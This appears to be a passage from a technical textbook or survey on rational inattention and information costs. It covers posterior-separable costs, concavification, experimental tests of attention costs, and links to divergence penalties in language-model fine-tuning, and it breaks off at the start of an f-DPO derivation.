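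The textbook argues that reinforcement learning with reverse KL preserves a model's old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, which minimizes a forward KL. The labels for the two divergences would suggest the opposite. In the textbook's account, supervised fine-tuning pulls probability away from the model's old behavior to cover the new demonstrations, whereas reinforcement learning can shift the new behavior toward its target and leave the old behavior undisturbed.

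*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues against labeling one direction of KL "mode-seeking" and the other "mass-covering". It shows that when the penalty is weak, or when several correct answers earn the same reward, the optimal policies for both directions tend to concentrate on few answers. The general solution explains the equal-reward case and extends it beyond KL, because a response's density ratio depends only on its reward. Under any strictly convex generator, two equally rewarded answers therefore keep the relative frequency they had in the reference. If the reference produces one correct proof ninety times as often as another with the same reward, so does the tuned policy, however high that reward is. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore rescale the rewards so that the optimal policy gives substantial probability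 to every high-reward region. In their experiments on language models and on models that generate molecules, rescaling improved diversity with either direction of KL, while neither direction improved it without rescaling.

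## Posterior-separable costs of attention

Most of the costs that economists use instead of mutual information apply a convex function to density ratios, as f-divergence penalties do, but they group the ratios differently. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a state after a recommendation of action $a$, divided by its prior probability, is the same density ratio, $P(a\mid\omega)/P(a)$. For each action, a posterior-separable cost applies a single convex function to the ratios for all the states together, so it can make some pairs of states harder to tell apart than others.

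### Definitions

Let $\mu$ be the prior and $p_s$ the posterior belief after signal $s$, which occurs with overall probability $P(s)$. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2017), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, call a cost posterior-separable if it has the form

$$C = \sum_s P(s)\,G_\mu(p_s) - G_\mu(\mu),$$

where $G_\mu$ is strictly convex. Subtracting $G_\mu(\mu)$ makes it free to learn nothing. The subscript allows a different function for every prior. If a single function $G$ serves for all priors, the cost is uniformly posterior-separable. Shannon's cost is the case $G(p) = -\lambda H(p)$, with $H$ the entropy and $\lambda$ the price per nat.

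Caplin and colleagues illustrate the definition with two equally likely states. A signal raises the belief in the first state to 0.8 with probability 0.25 and lowers it to 0.4 with probability 0.75. At $\lambda = 1$, the Shannon cost is 0.063, and the cost with $G(p) = (p-\tfrac12)^2$, where $p$ is the belief in the first state, is $0.25 \times 0.09 + 0.75 \times 0.01 = 0.03$. Spreading the posteriors further from the prior raises both costs because $G$ is convex in both cases. Adding a linear function to $G$ changes neither cost because the posteriors average to the prior.

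The quadratic function corresponds to a version of Tsallis entropy, which Caplin and colleagues offer as an alternative to Shannon entropy. Tsallis entropy does not require additivity, and its simplest version is $1-\sum_\omega p(\omega)^2$. With two states, $k/2$ times the expected fall in this quantity equals the expected value of $k(p-\tfrac12)^2$ minus its value at the prior.

### Finding the optimum by concavification

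The chooser's problem is to pick a set of posteriors and their frequencies, subject only to the posteriors averaging to the prior. Each posterior $p$ contributes a net value

$$N(p) = \max_a \sum_\omega p(\omega)\,u(a,\omega) - G(p),$$

the payoff of the best action at that belief minus the cost of holding it. With two states, $N$ is a curve over the interval from 0 to 1, usually with one hump per useful action. A chooser who stays at the prior gets the height of the curve there. One who splits the prior into two posteriors gets the height, above the prior, of the straight line joining the two points on the curve. The best attainable value is therefore the height at the prior of the lowest concave curve lying on or above $N$. Economists call the construction concavification.

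De Oliveira and Mensch (2026), in *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences*, describe the same solution using a plane that is lowest at the prior among all planes lying on or above the graph of $N$. This plane touches the graph at the optimal posteriors.

For the employer in the first section, with $\lambda = 1$, the line touches the curve at beliefs of 0.731 and 0.269 that the applicant is suitable. The employer hires at the higher belief and rejects at the lower one. With a prior of 0.6, the two beliefs average to the prior only if the employer hires with frequency 0.716, the figure given earlier. If the share of suitable applicants rises to 0.7, the two posteriors stay the same and the employer hires 93.3 percent of the time. If the share rises above 0.731, the employer gathers no information and hires everyone. Caplin and colleagues use the term locally invariant posteriors for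 the property that the posteriors stay fixed as the prior moves between them. This axiom separates uniformly posterior-separable costs from the wider class, in which $G_\mu$ can change with the prior.

The plane also limits how many actions the chooser needs. With three states, beliefs fill a triangle. Suppose the plane touches the graph at ten beliefs, and the prior is a weighted average of them. Then the prior lies inside, or on the edge of, a triangle formed by just three of the ten, so three posteriors are enough. In general, the chooser needs no more posteriors than there are states. The chooser also gains nothing from two different posteriors that lead to the same action. Merging them leaves the expected payoff unchanged, since the payoff of a fixed action is linear in beliefs, and lowers the cost, since $G$ is strictly convex.

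Under a posterior-separable cost, there is always an optimal choice rule that uses no more actions than there are states. Bloedel and colleagues credit this result to Denti's *Posterior Separable Cost of Information* (2022). When there are ties, rules that use more actions can also be optimal, but they are never necessary. For example, in a model with three states of health, a household choosing among a thousand insurance plans needs to consider at most three of them. Under Csiszár information, the state-by-state cost built from f-divergences, an optimal rule sometimes needs one more action than there are states.

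### A guessing task

Suppose two states are equally likely and the chooser earns $w$ for naming the right one. By symmetry the chooser splits the prior into beliefs $p$ and $1-p$ and guesses the likelier state, which is correct with probability $p$. Under the quadratic cost the net payoff is

$$w\,p - k\,(p-\tfrac12)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac12 + \frac{w}{2k}$$

until $p$ reaches 1, at $w = k$. From then on the chooser is always right.

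For a fair comparison, the Shannon cost should agree with the quadratic one when stakes are low. Close to $p = \tfrac12$ the Shannon cost is approximately $2\lambda(p-\tfrac12)^2$, so the two match if $\lambda = k/2$. The probability of a correct guess is then $1/(1+e^{-2w/k})$. With $k = 1$:

| Reward $w$ | Quadratic cost | Shannon cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.98 |

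Complete certainty has a finite total cost of 0.25 under the quadratic cost and 0.35 under the Shannon cost. Under the quadratic cost, the marginal cost of accuracy rises only to $k$, so a reward of $k$ is enough to make complete certainty optimal. Under the Shannon cost, the marginal cost is $\lambda\log[p/(1-p)]$, which grows without bound as $p$ approaches 1, so no finite reward is enough.

A chi-squared penalty with weight $\beta = k/2$ gives the same probabilities as the quadratic cost when the reference policy produces two responses equally often and their rewards differ by $w$.

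### What mutual information ignores

The example can be extended from two states to ten. A cluster of 1 to 10 dots appears briefly on a screen, each number being equally likely, and the chooser earns 1 for saying correctly whether there are more than 5. With $\lambda = 0.5$, Matějka and McKay's formula gives a probability of answering "high" of 0.12 for every number from 1 to 5 and 0.88 for every number from 6 to 10, so the chooser is as likely to be wrong about 5 or 6 as about 1 or 10.

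This follows from the formula, since a state enters it only through the payoffs of the actions. Hébert and Woodford (2020), in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, trace the result to a symmetry of mutual information, under which any two states with the same prior probability are equally hard to distinguish. A jump in payoffs between neighboring states therefore produces a jump in behavior. But they point out that in perceptual experiments the frequency of an answer changes smoothly with the stimulus, even where the payoff jumps.

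Caplin and colleagues define this feature as invariance under compression, meaning that behavior stays the same when an analyst merges states with identical payoffs or splits one state into several with the same payoffs. Among uniformly posterior-separable costs, only Shannon's has this property. They regard it as an ideal form of limited attention, in which only differences that affect payoffs matter. This ideal is reasonable for a reader who can skip irrelevant paragraphs, but it is a poor description of perceptual tasks such as counting dots.

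The Tsallis-based cost also treats all ten numbers symmetrically, so it too predicts a jump between 5 and 6. Changing the entropy is therefore not enough to make the cost depend on the distance between numbers. The same high-or-low signal also has a fifth of the cost when it is spread over ten states instead of two, because squared probabilities shrink as the probability is divided more finely. With $k=1$, the chooser would answer perfectly at a reward of 0.2, where the two-state version required 1. An analyst who uses this cost must therefore decide how finely to divide the world before predicting anything, and cannot base that decision on the payoffs.

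### Costs that include distance

Hébert and Woodford begin with a list of neighborhoods, which are sets of states that resemble one another and which may overlap. Their cost is uniformly posterior-separable, and it amounts to a weighted sum of mutual informations, one for each neighborhood $X_i$:

$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\mu(X_i)\; I(\omega;s\mid \omega\in X_i).$$

Here $\mu(X_i)$ is the prior probability of the neighborhood $X_i$, and $I(\omega;s\mid\omega\in X_i)$ is how much the signal reveals about the state, given that the state lies in $X_i$. The constant $c_i$ sets how hard it is to tell apart the states in $X_i$. When the only neighborhood contains every state, the formula reduces to Shannon's cost.

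For the dots, let the neighborhoods be the nine pairs of adjacent numbers, each with $c_i = 1$. Shannon's chooser uses a signal whose probability of "high" rises in one step, from 0.12 for 5 to 0.88 for 6. Only that pair contributes to the signal's neighborhood cost, which is 0.065. A more gradual signal gives "high" with probabilities 0.70, 0.85, 0.93, 0.96 and 0.96 for the numbers 6 to 10, with mirror-image errors for 5 down to 1. It is also right 88 percent of the time on average, but its neighborhood cost is only 0.027. Several small steps have a lower neighborhood cost than one large step because the information in a small difference grows with the square of that difference. Mutual information, in contrast, is higher for the gradual signal (0.369) than for the single step (0.326). A chooser with neighborhood costs therefore makes more errors near the threshold and fewer far from it.

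When the state varies continuously along a line, the cost of adjacent pairs becomes the average Fisher information, which measures how sharply a signal separates neighboring values. If the signal's noise is normally distributed, this cost is proportional to precision, the reciprocal of the variance. Mutual information grows with the logarithm of precision, so each doubling of precision adds the same amount to the cost. The two costs also differ when the state has several dimensions and only one affects payoffs. With mutual information, the chooser learns only about that dimension, but with Fisher information, the optimal signal is the one that varies most closely with it and may also carry information about the others.

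Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *The Cost of Information*, start from the cost of producing evidence. They impose two main requirements. The first is that two independent experiments cost the sum of their individual costs, so calling 100 customers should cost ten times as much as calling ten. The second is that an experiment that works only half the time, and otherwise reveals nothing, costs half as much as one that always works. Mutual information violates the first requirement. A test that is right three times in four removes 0.131 nats of uncertainty about a fair coin, so ten such tests would have to remove 1.31 nats, but the coin has only 0.693 nats of uncertainty to remove.

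With a continuity condition, the requirements leave one formula:

$$C = \sum_{i,j} b_{ij}\, D(P_i\,\|\,P_j),$$

where $P_i$ is the distribution of signals in state $i$ and $D$ is the KL divergence. The coefficient $b_{ij}$ is the price of evidence against state $j$ when the truth is $i$. For states that are numbers, Pomatto and colleagues add that difficulty should depend only on distance, and that a measurement with standard normal error should cost the same whatever the possible values are. The coefficients must then be $\kappa/(i-j)^2$ for some constant $\kappa$, and evidence separating 5 from 6 is 81 times as expensive per unit as evidence separating 1 from 10.

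No signal with finite cost can rule out a state, so certainty is impossible. In the two-state guessing task, with the coefficients equal and matched to the quadratic cost at low stakes, the probability of a correct guess is 0.72, 0.83 and 0.92 at rewards of 0.5, 1 and 2. The cost is posterior-separable for each prior, but it is not uniformly posterior-separable because its $G_\mu$ depends on the prior.

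Bloedel and colleagues propose a third replacement, nested Shannon entropy, which is uniformly posterior-separable. The analyst sorts similar states into nests, and the chooser learns first which nest contains the state and then which state within the nest it is. If every state belongs to exactly one nest, the cost is

$$C = \lambda_0\, I(\text{nest};s) + \sum_n \lambda_n\,\mu(n)\, I(\omega;s\mid \omega\in n).$$

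If both stages have the same weight, the cost reduces to that of mutual information, because information about the nest and information within it add up to information about the state. A higher weight within nests makes similar states harder to tell apart. Suppose the weight is $\lambda_0 = 0.5$ on information about the nest and $\lambda_n = 1$ on information within it, and a correct guess earns a reward of 1. A chooser guessing between two equally likely states is right 88 percent of the time if the states are in different nests and 73 percent of the time if they are in the same nest.

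This form is useful because its solution stays explicit. Bloedel and colleagues show that, for any posterior-separable cost, the posterior behind each action is the gradient of the conjugate of $G$, evaluated at the action's payoffs minus a term for each state. No simple expression is known for the conjugates of the neighborhood and constant-marginal-cost forms, but nested Shannon entropy has a simple conjugate and leads to behavior resembling nested logit, a standard model in which consumers choose among groups of similar products.

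### Sequential learning

A formula for the cost of a whole signal says nothing about how the chooser gets it. People usually learn in stages and decide at each stage whether to continue. Zhong (2020), in *The Indirect Cost of Information*, gives a short proof that ties uniform posterior separability to this process. Suppose that splitting a signal into stages never changes its expected total cost, and let $F(\mu)$ be the cost of learning the truth completely from belief $\mu$. One can learn the truth at once, or first obtain some signal with cost $C$ and then learn the rest. The two routes must cost the same:

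$$F(\mu) = C + \sum_s P(s)\,F(p_s).$$

Solving for $C$ gives a uniformly posterior-separable cost with $G = -F$. Conversely, every uniformly posterior-separable cost adds up across stages in this way, because the intermediate terms cancel.

Splitting learning into very small stages shows what $G$ represents. Suppose each small change in belief costs $k$ times its square. Changes in a Bayesian's belief are uncorrelated, so the expected total cost is $k$ times the variance of the final belief, whatever path the belief took. In the guessing task, this is the quadratic cost. Shannon's cost replaces the constant $k$ with $\lambda/[2p(1-p)]$, which rises as the chooser becomes surer. With $\lambda = k/2$, this multiplier is $k$ at even odds and about $25k$ at a belief of 0.99, which is why the Shannon chooser never finishes learning.

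Stephen Morris and Philipp Strack obtained an early result of this kind. They considered a chooser who watches a noisy signal of constant quality, pays by the minute and stops at will. As Zhong reports, the expected total is uniformly posterior-separable. With two states,

$$G(p) = \gamma\,(2p-1)\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

for some constant $\gamma$. A minute of observation moves a nearly certain belief very little, so a squared change at 0.99 costs about 640 times as much as one at even odds. Hébert and Woodford had the opposite direction in earlier work: if the price of a small change may depend on the current belief in any way one likes, every uniformly posterior-separable cost can result from sequential sampling.

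*The Cost of Optimally Acquired Information* (Bloedel and Zhong, 2020) studies which information costs can arise when the chooser can use any sequence of experiments. It distinguishes the direct cost of a single experiment from the indirect cost, which is the lowest expected total cost of producing a given signal. Under an indirect cost, more informative signals cost at least as much as less informative ones, and splitting a signal into two stages never lowers its expected cost. Among sufficiently smooth costs, exactly the uniformly posterior-separable ones have both properties.

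That strongly supports the class, but Bloedel and Zhong also show that the indirect cost is uniformly posterior-separable only if learning gradually, in many tiny steps, never costs more than learning all at once. A drug company that pays a large fixed fee for each clinical trial does not meet this condition, so its costs will generally fall outside the class.

Requiring in addition that independent experiments have additive costs leaves what Bloedel and Zhong call total information:

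$$C = \sum_{i,j} \mu(i)\,\gamma_{ij}\,D(P_i\,\|\,P_j).$$

This cost differs from Pomatto and colleagues' formula only in the factor $\mu(i)$, the prior probability of state $i$. With two states and equal coefficients, it is Morris and Strack's cost.

### Testing for posterior separability

Nobody observes an attention cost directly. Caplin and colleagues assume that an analyst records how often a person takes each action in each state. The analyst can then use Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior behind each action from these frequencies and the prior.

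An older test applies to attention costs of any form. When a person faces several decision problems with the same prior, the signals can be reassigned in a cycle, so that the second problem gets the signal used in the first, and so on, until the first gets the signal used in the last. This leaves the total cost of attention unchanged, so if it would have raised the total payoff, the person's choices cannot have been optimal.

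Denti's conditions use the fact that, under posterior separability, each posterior has its own cost. The analyst can therefore exchange individual posteriors between problems, as long as those in each problem still average to the prior, and again the total payoff must not rise. This test is much more demanding than one that exchanges whole signals, because many more exchanges are possible. Extending the test to data from different priors checks for uniform posterior separability. The analyst needs the full posteriors, not just the posterior means of an unknown quantity. *Posterior-Mean Separable Costs of Information Acquisition* (2023) contains an example that passes Denti's condition but fails the corresponding condition for means.

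De Oliveira and Mensch instead use a person's preferences among menus of actions before any learning takes place. They prove that two axioms characterize posterior-separable costs that satisfy a mild smoothness condition. Under the first, which concerns irrelevant options, if a person values each of two menus no more than the options common to both, then combining the menus adds no value either. The second requires every menu to have an "ignorance equivalent", a single action that the person values as highly as the menu and that adds no value when included in it. The plane in the concavification gives the payoffs of this action. In the guessing task with a quadratic cost, $k = 1$ and $w = 0.5$, the plane is flat at a height of 0.3125, so the chooser is indifferent between playing the game with optimal attention and accepting a sure 0.3125 without looking.

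### Should the cost depend on the prior?

Under mutual information, the cost of a blood test depends on what the patient already believes, whereas a laboratory charges every patient the same price. A test that is right 90 percent of the time, whether or not the patient has the disease, removes an average of 0.368 nats of uncertainty for a patient who starts at even odds. For a patient who is already 99 percent sure of the answer, it removes an average of 0.017 nats, so the same test has less than a twentieth of the cost.

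Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini argue in *Experimental Cost of Information* (2021) that every bounded uniformly posterior-separable cost is inconsistent with assigning each experiment a fixed cost that doesn't depend on the prior, because the cost of any given experiment vanishes as the prior approaches certainty.

They show the consequences in a bargaining game from the economist Doron Ravid. A seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer for a good worth $v$, in a contract so complicated that the buyer must pay attention to learn the price. Suppose the buyer is certain that the price will be $t$. With entropy-based costs, checking the contract then has zero cost, because there is no uncertainty to remove. The buyer can therefore check it, accept $t$ and refuse anything else, so the seller does best to offer $t$. This works for every $t$ up to $v$, so the theory does not predict which price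 the seller will offer.

Ravid restores a prediction by considering only equilibria that survive small doubts about the seller's offer. If trade takes place at all, the seller asks for the full $v$ and the buyer accepts with probability $1 - k/v$, where $k$ is the unit cost of information. Denti and colleagues instead compute the cost of each experiment at one fixed reference prior, whatever the buyer believes. The game then needs no refinement, and if the cost is built from entropy, behavior keeps a logit-like form.

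Bloedel and Zhong reply that the objection presupposes learning in a single step. If the chooser can stop early, expected cost depends on the prior even when every price is fixed. Consider an inspection that passes 99 percent of sound machines and half of the faulty ones, priced by Pomatto and colleagues' formula with both coefficients equal to 1. The two KL divergences are 0.64 and 1.61, so in one step the inspection costs 2.25 regardless of what the inspector believes. The inspector could also take many tiny measurements, priced by the same formula, and stop once the evidence is as strong as the inspection's result would have been. Sound machines take less time on average than faulty ones, and the expected cost is

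$$2\,\big[\mu(\text{sound})\times 0.64 + \mu(\text{faulty})\times 1.61\big].$$

If 90 percent of the machines are sound, this cost is 1.47, a saving of about a third. If only 10 percent are sound, it is 3.03, so the inspector should do the whole inspection at once. Bloedel and Zhong prove more generally that, under regularity conditions and apart from trivial cases, any cost that sequential optimization cannot reduce must depend on the prior.

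This answers the claim that costs must never depend on the prior, but it does not justify using mutual information. Denti and colleagues accept that a cost may depend on the prior, but object to the way mutual information does. They show that when each step has a fixed cost, even sequential learning cannot produce a cost that always falls as the prior grows more certain, regardless of which state the prior favors. In the inspection example, gradual learning costs less as the inspector grows surer that the machine is sound, but more as the inspector grows surer that it is faulty, and the cost never falls to zero. Derivations of Shannon's cost from sequential sampling avoid this problem by letting the cost of a step vary with the chooser's current belief. Bloedel and Zhong's own theorem shows that fixed step costs can produce a uniformly posterior-separable cost only when there are two states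 and the cost is total information with equal coefficients.

Mutual information is easier to defend as a cost of absorbing existing information than as a cost of producing it. Pomatto and colleagues illustrate the difference with a newspaper. A reader who already knows the news gets through the page quickly, but the reporter's expenses are the same whoever reads it. Bloedel and Zhong make the same distinction, recommending mutual information for processing and total information for production. The dispute has no effect on predicted behavior when one person faces one decision with a known prior. It matters when the prior is part of the outcome, as in the bargaining game, or when an analyst estimates a cost under one prior and applies it under another.

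## What laboratory experiments show about attention costs

To test an attention cost, an experimenter has to know the right answer, control the reward for it and watch people choose many times. Most of the evidence comes from counting tasks, which make all three easy.

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, showed students at New York University and Columbia screens of 100 red and blue balls and paid them according to their choices and the number of red balls. The students had no time limit, so anyone could have counted the balls, but very few did. In two of the four experiments, they were paid in probability points, each of which adds one percentage point to the chance of winning a cash prize. Twenty points are worth exactly twice as much as ten to anyone who maximizes expected utility, which may not be true of dollars.

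### Four experiments with colored balls

Dean and Neligh had 52 people judge whether 49 or 51 balls were red, 50 times at each of four reward levels (5, 40, 70 and 95 points toward a $40 prize). Whatever form the attention cost takes, accuracy should not fall as the reward rises. Eighty-one percent of the subjects did not significantly violate either this condition or a companion condition that people use their information sensibly.

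Under Shannon's cost, the log-odds of a correct answer must be proportional to the reward, so they should be 19 times as large at 95 points as at 5. Average accuracy rose only from 67 percent at 5 points to 75 percent at 95. A person with Shannon's cost who is right 75 percent of the time at 95 points would be right 51 percent of the time at 5.

Averaging can produce a flat curve like this even if everyone has a Shannon cost. Suppose the cost is 1 point per nat for half the subjects and 1,000 for the other half. The first half are almost always right and the second half are guessing, so average accuracy rises only from 74.7 percent when the reward is 5 points to 76.2 percent when it is 95. Dean and Neligh therefore also compared pairs of rewards within each person. In 66 of 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than Shannon's cost implies, and in 8 it rose faster. The same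 problem could arise within one person if some screens are easier than others, but Dean and Neligh expected difficulty to vary little with 100 randomly placed balls.

In the experiment on priors, 54 people earned $10 for correctly identifying whether there were 47 or 53 red balls. The probability of 47 was 0.5, 0.6, 0.75 or 0.85, and the subjects knew it. Shannon's cost implies locally invariant posteriors. Someone who is right 70 percent of the time at even odds should therefore hold the same posteriors when the prior is 0.6, but at 0.75 should stop looking and always name the likelier state. Between 27 and 35 percent of the people who should have stopped looking did so, compared with 0 to 13 percent of those who should have continued.

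The evidence on whether the posteriors stayed fixed is also mixed. Among people who clearly should have kept looking, only one of six comparisons showed a significant change, but these groups had only ten and eight members at the two higher priors. In an earlier draft, Dean and Neligh (2017) sorted people less strictly, which made the groups larger. In that analysis, the posterior behind the less likely answer was significantly less certain at priors of 0.75 and 0.85 than at even odds.

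In one experiment, Dean and Neligh tested whether attention adjusts at all by adding an option to a choice. The 28 subjects first chose between a safe 50 points and a second option worth slightly more than 50 with 51 red balls and clearly less with 49. They had little reason to look closely, and with 51 red balls they chose the second option 28 percent of the time. Dean and Neligh then added a third option, worth 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. This made it worthwhile to find out how many red balls there were, and people who found 51 now had a reason to take the second option. With 51 red balls, they now chose it 56 percent of the time. If people had random tastes or a signal of fixed quality, adding an option could never make them choose an existing one more often. Shannon's cost and many other costs allow the increase.

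In the last experiment, 23 people earned $10 for correctly judging whether the number of red balls was in the lower or upper half of a set of possible numbers. The set contained between 8 and 20 equally likely numbers, centered near 50. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points for each ball of distance from 50, whereas Shannon's cost predicts the same accuracy for every number in a half. The 2017 draft also reports a version with letters, in which 24 other people had to say whether the most frequent letter in a grid came before or after N in the alphabet. Distance from N had no detectable effect. The symmetry of Shannon's cost therefore failed for quantities that look alike when they are close, but was a fair approximation for letters, whose alphabetical neighbors do not look especially alike.

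Dean and Neligh then fitted several cost functions to the pooled choices. The table gives the Bayesian information criterion for each, which measures misfit and adds a penalty for extra parameters, so lower is better.

| Cost | Changed rewards | Many states | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 379 | 485 | 1,689 |
| Neighborhood, Shannon entropy | 379 | 326 | 1,690 |
| Neighborhood, mutual information raised to a power | 55 | 334 | 670 |
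| Neighborhood, generalized entropy | 56 | 334 | 647 |

Neighborhoods account for the effect of distance, and a more flexible curve accounts for the weak response to reward. In the published article, Dean and Neligh (2023) likewise conclude that the best-fitting cost needs both. These results don't clearly support posterior separability, because mutual information raised to a power, which is not posterior-separable, fits the changed-reward data as well as generalized entropy does. That cost also best described 43 percent of the individuals in the experiment on priors, more than any other cost did.

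Generalized entropy is built from a power of each posterior probability. With two equally likely states, it leads to the same accuracy as a Csiszár cost whose Cressie–Read generator has the same exponent. The exponent estimated from the changed-reward experiment is $-11.4$, compared with 1 for Shannon and 2 for chi-squared. The subjects therefore departed from Shannon in the opposite direction from chi-squared, a cost under which a finite reward is enough for perfect accuracy.

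### Individual response curves

Dewan and Neligh (2020), in *Estimating information cost functions in models of rational inattention*, measured how accuracy responds to reward in much finer steps. At Columbia, 81 people saw between 38 and 42 dots and had to give the exact number. They did this once at each whole-number reward from 1 to 100 points. Five possible answers distinguish the theories better than two. With two, a Shannon cost and a cost on the precision of normally distributed signals both predict an accuracy curve that is steepest at the start and then flattens. With five, the Shannon cost predicts an S-shaped curve, while the precision cost still predicts one that only flattens.

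In Dewan and Neligh's experiment, the behavior of 70 of the 81 participants was consistent with some attention cost, and 42 of these 70 became detectably more accurate as rewards rose. Dewan and Neligh fitted nine kinds of curve to each of the 42. Shannon's cost fitted best for 19 people, a fixed cost of attention for 10, Tsallis entropy for 7 and normally distributed signals for 6.

Shannon's cost does better here than in Dean and Neligh's experiment, partly because of how the costs were compared. The comparison leaves out the 28 people whose accuracy did not respond, and their behavior is hard to explain with Shannon's cost unless they were guessing or always right. Each remaining curve is fitted to 100 right-or-wrong answers, and the selection criterion penalizes extra parameters, which favors Shannon's one-parameter curve. Dewan and Neligh also restricted the Tsallis exponent to positive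 values, which excludes the value of $-11.4$ that fitted the pooled data on colored balls.

The fixed-cost group jumped from one level of accuracy to another at some reward. Such a jump rules out only a strictly convex cost, although Dewan and Neligh interpret it as a sign that the cost is not convex. Suppose accuracy of 0.3 is free and raising it to 0.8 has a fixed cost of 30 points, so a person makes the jump at a reward of 60. A convex cost gives the same jump if it rises steadily by 60 points per unit of accuracy from 0.3 to 0.8 and accuracy above 0.8 is not allowed.

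### Recovering a cost from choices

A competitive firm's supply curve reveals its costs, because the firm produces until marginal cost equals the price. Caplin, Csaba and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inattention, Competitive Supply, and Psychometrics*, apply the same reasoning to attention. If $P(w)$ is the accuracy that a person chooses at reward $w$, the cost of that accuracy is

$$C\big(P(w)\big) = w\,P(w) - \int_0^w P(s)\,ds .$$

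In the two-state guessing task with a quadratic cost and $k=1$, accuracy at reward $w$ was $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{w}{2}$. At a reward of 0.5, the formula gives $0.375 - 0.3125 = 0.0625$, which equals the true cost, $(0.75-0.5)^2$. The general version replaces accuracy with expected payoff and works for any set of actions whose payoffs scale together. It recovers the lowest cost of reaching each payoff, but not the costs of signals that nobody chose. At a jump, the cost between the two ends is known only to lie on or above the straight line joining them.

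In an online test of the method, each of 814 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw 24 polygons at a time and had to say whether there were more seven-sided or nine-sided ones. The difference was 1, 2, 3 or 6 polygons, and rewards ranged from 0 to 32 points toward a $10 prize. In the easiest version, people were right more than 70 percent of the time with no reward, and the method assigns no attention cost to accuracy reached without a reward.

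The recovered costs were small. At a difference of one polygon, people reached an expected payoff of 20 percent of the prize with 76 percent accuracy, at a cost of about 1.1 percent of the prize's value. At a difference of six, they reached the same payoff with 92 percent accuracy, at a cost of 0.8 percent.

Those figures describe a single representative person, fitted to 402 of the 814 workers. The rest spent less than five minutes on the experiment and did no better than chance. Time spent is itself a choice about attention, so excluding them probably removes many of the people for whom attention is most costly. Lowering the time cutoff raised the estimated costs, although the overall pattern remained.

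The method also assumes that people allocate their attention well. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, varied the reward for accuracy and asked people how much they would pay for an easier task. Demand for the easier task rose with the reward, but by less than it would have if people had judged their own attention costs correctly. Howard (2024), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, used millions of online chess moves to compare the benefit of thinking longer with the harm of having less time for later moves. Skilled players balanced the two, but weaker players spent too long on their moves. If people misjudge their attention costs, a cost estimated from their choices reflects both the effort and their mistakes about it.

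### Testing posterior separability on data

Choices can fail Denti's test, which exchanges single posteriors between tasks, even when accuracy rises with reward. In a hypothetical example with two equally likely states, a person gives one of two answers based on their belief that the first state is true. Those beliefs are 0.7 and 0.3 when a correct answer earns 40 points, and 0.9 and 0.35 when it earns 70. Accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.718, but the belief of 0.35 lies between the two beliefs used at the lower reward. Some of the probability on 0.35 can therefore be moved to the 40-point task in exchange for a mixture of 0.3 and 0.7 with the same average. Under posterior separability, the total cost stays the same. Each unit of probability exchanged adds 0.05 to accuracy in the 70-point task and subtracts 0.05 in the 40-point task, a net gain of 1.5 points, so the original choices cannot have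 been optimal. Choices pass the test only if both beliefs are at least as extreme at the higher reward as at the lower one.

Denti tested posterior separability on experimental data and concluded that it is a compelling assumption in some situations but not in others, for which he proposes a more general cost. A linear program can run the test on any finite set of choices, and an index measures how badly the choices fail it.

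Uniform posterior separability is harder to test. Denti notes that Dean and Neligh's experiment on priors cannot test it, because the actions and payoffs were always the same. One could always suppose a cost that exactly cancels the payoff from information, making every signal equally good. Dean and Neligh rule this out when they predict fixed posteriors, because they assume a strictly convex cost.

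An experiment that raised the reward and changed the prior together would be a real test of uniform posterior separability, and Denti doubts the assumption would look reasonable there. Under this assumption, someone who learns the state perfectly for 70 points when the states are equally likely must also do so for 95 points, even when one state is almost certain.

### Which generators the choices can identify

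Bloedel and colleagues show that Csiszár costs allow a much wider range of response curves than Shannon's does. The price of this flexibility is that one curve may not reveal which generator produced it. Suppose there are $n$ equally likely states, and naming the right one earns $w$. A right answer has density ratio $nP$, and each wrong answer has ratio $n(1-P)/(n-1)$. With the price of information included in $f$, optimal accuracy satisfies

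$$w = f'(nP) - f'\!\left(\frac{n(1-P)}{n-1}\right).$$

With two states, the ratios are $2P$ and $2-2P$, which are the same distance $x$ from one. The response curve determines only the difference between the link function's values at $1+x$ and $1-x$. Adding any function of $x^2$ to the link leaves that difference unchanged, so a continuum of generators fits the same curve, provided the link still increases. For example, the chi-squared link $t-1$ and the Cressie–Read link with exponent 3, $(t^2-1)/2$, both give $P = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{w}{4}$.

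At $w=1.5$, both generators give 87.5 percent accuracy with two states, but with three states accuracy is 67 percent under chi-squared and 61 percent under exponent 3. Full response curves for two and three states are enough to determine the link $f'$. At the same ratio $1+x$ for the right answer, the two curves differ in $w$ by $f'(1-x/2) - f'(1-x)$. Adding up this difference at $x$, $x/2$, $x/4$ and so on gives the link everywhere below 1, and the original curves then give it for ratios from 1 to 3.

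The second curve has to come from a task with more possible answers. Making the shapes harder to tell apart, as in the polygon experiment, may change the cost function itself, in which case it does not help to identify that function. The argument also assumes that all states are equally easy to confuse with one another, and Dewan and Neligh report that this was generally not true of their dots.

These experiments give little guidance on which penalty to use in fine-tuning, where density ratios can be far larger. With two equally likely answers no ratio can exceed 2, and with five none can exceed 5, but in fine-tuning an overrated response may become thousands of times more likely than under the reference policy. The estimate of $-11.4$ reflects the generator's behavior at ratios below 1, where the cost of making wrong answers rarer rises steeply. As a fine-tuning penalty, a Cressie–Read generator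 with that exponent would have a marginal penalty of at most $0.08\beta$, so it would barely limit how much probability a rare response with an inflated reward could gain.

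## Preference optimization with divergences other than KL

DPO trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model because, under reverse KL, a response's density ratio determines its reward up to a constant. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, worked out which other divergences have this property and called the resulting methods f-DPO.

### From policy to reward

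The derivation starts from the penalized objective for one prompt, with the requirement $\pi(y)\ge 0$ written as a separate constraint. Each response then has a multiplier $\alpha(y)\ge 0$, and at the optimum

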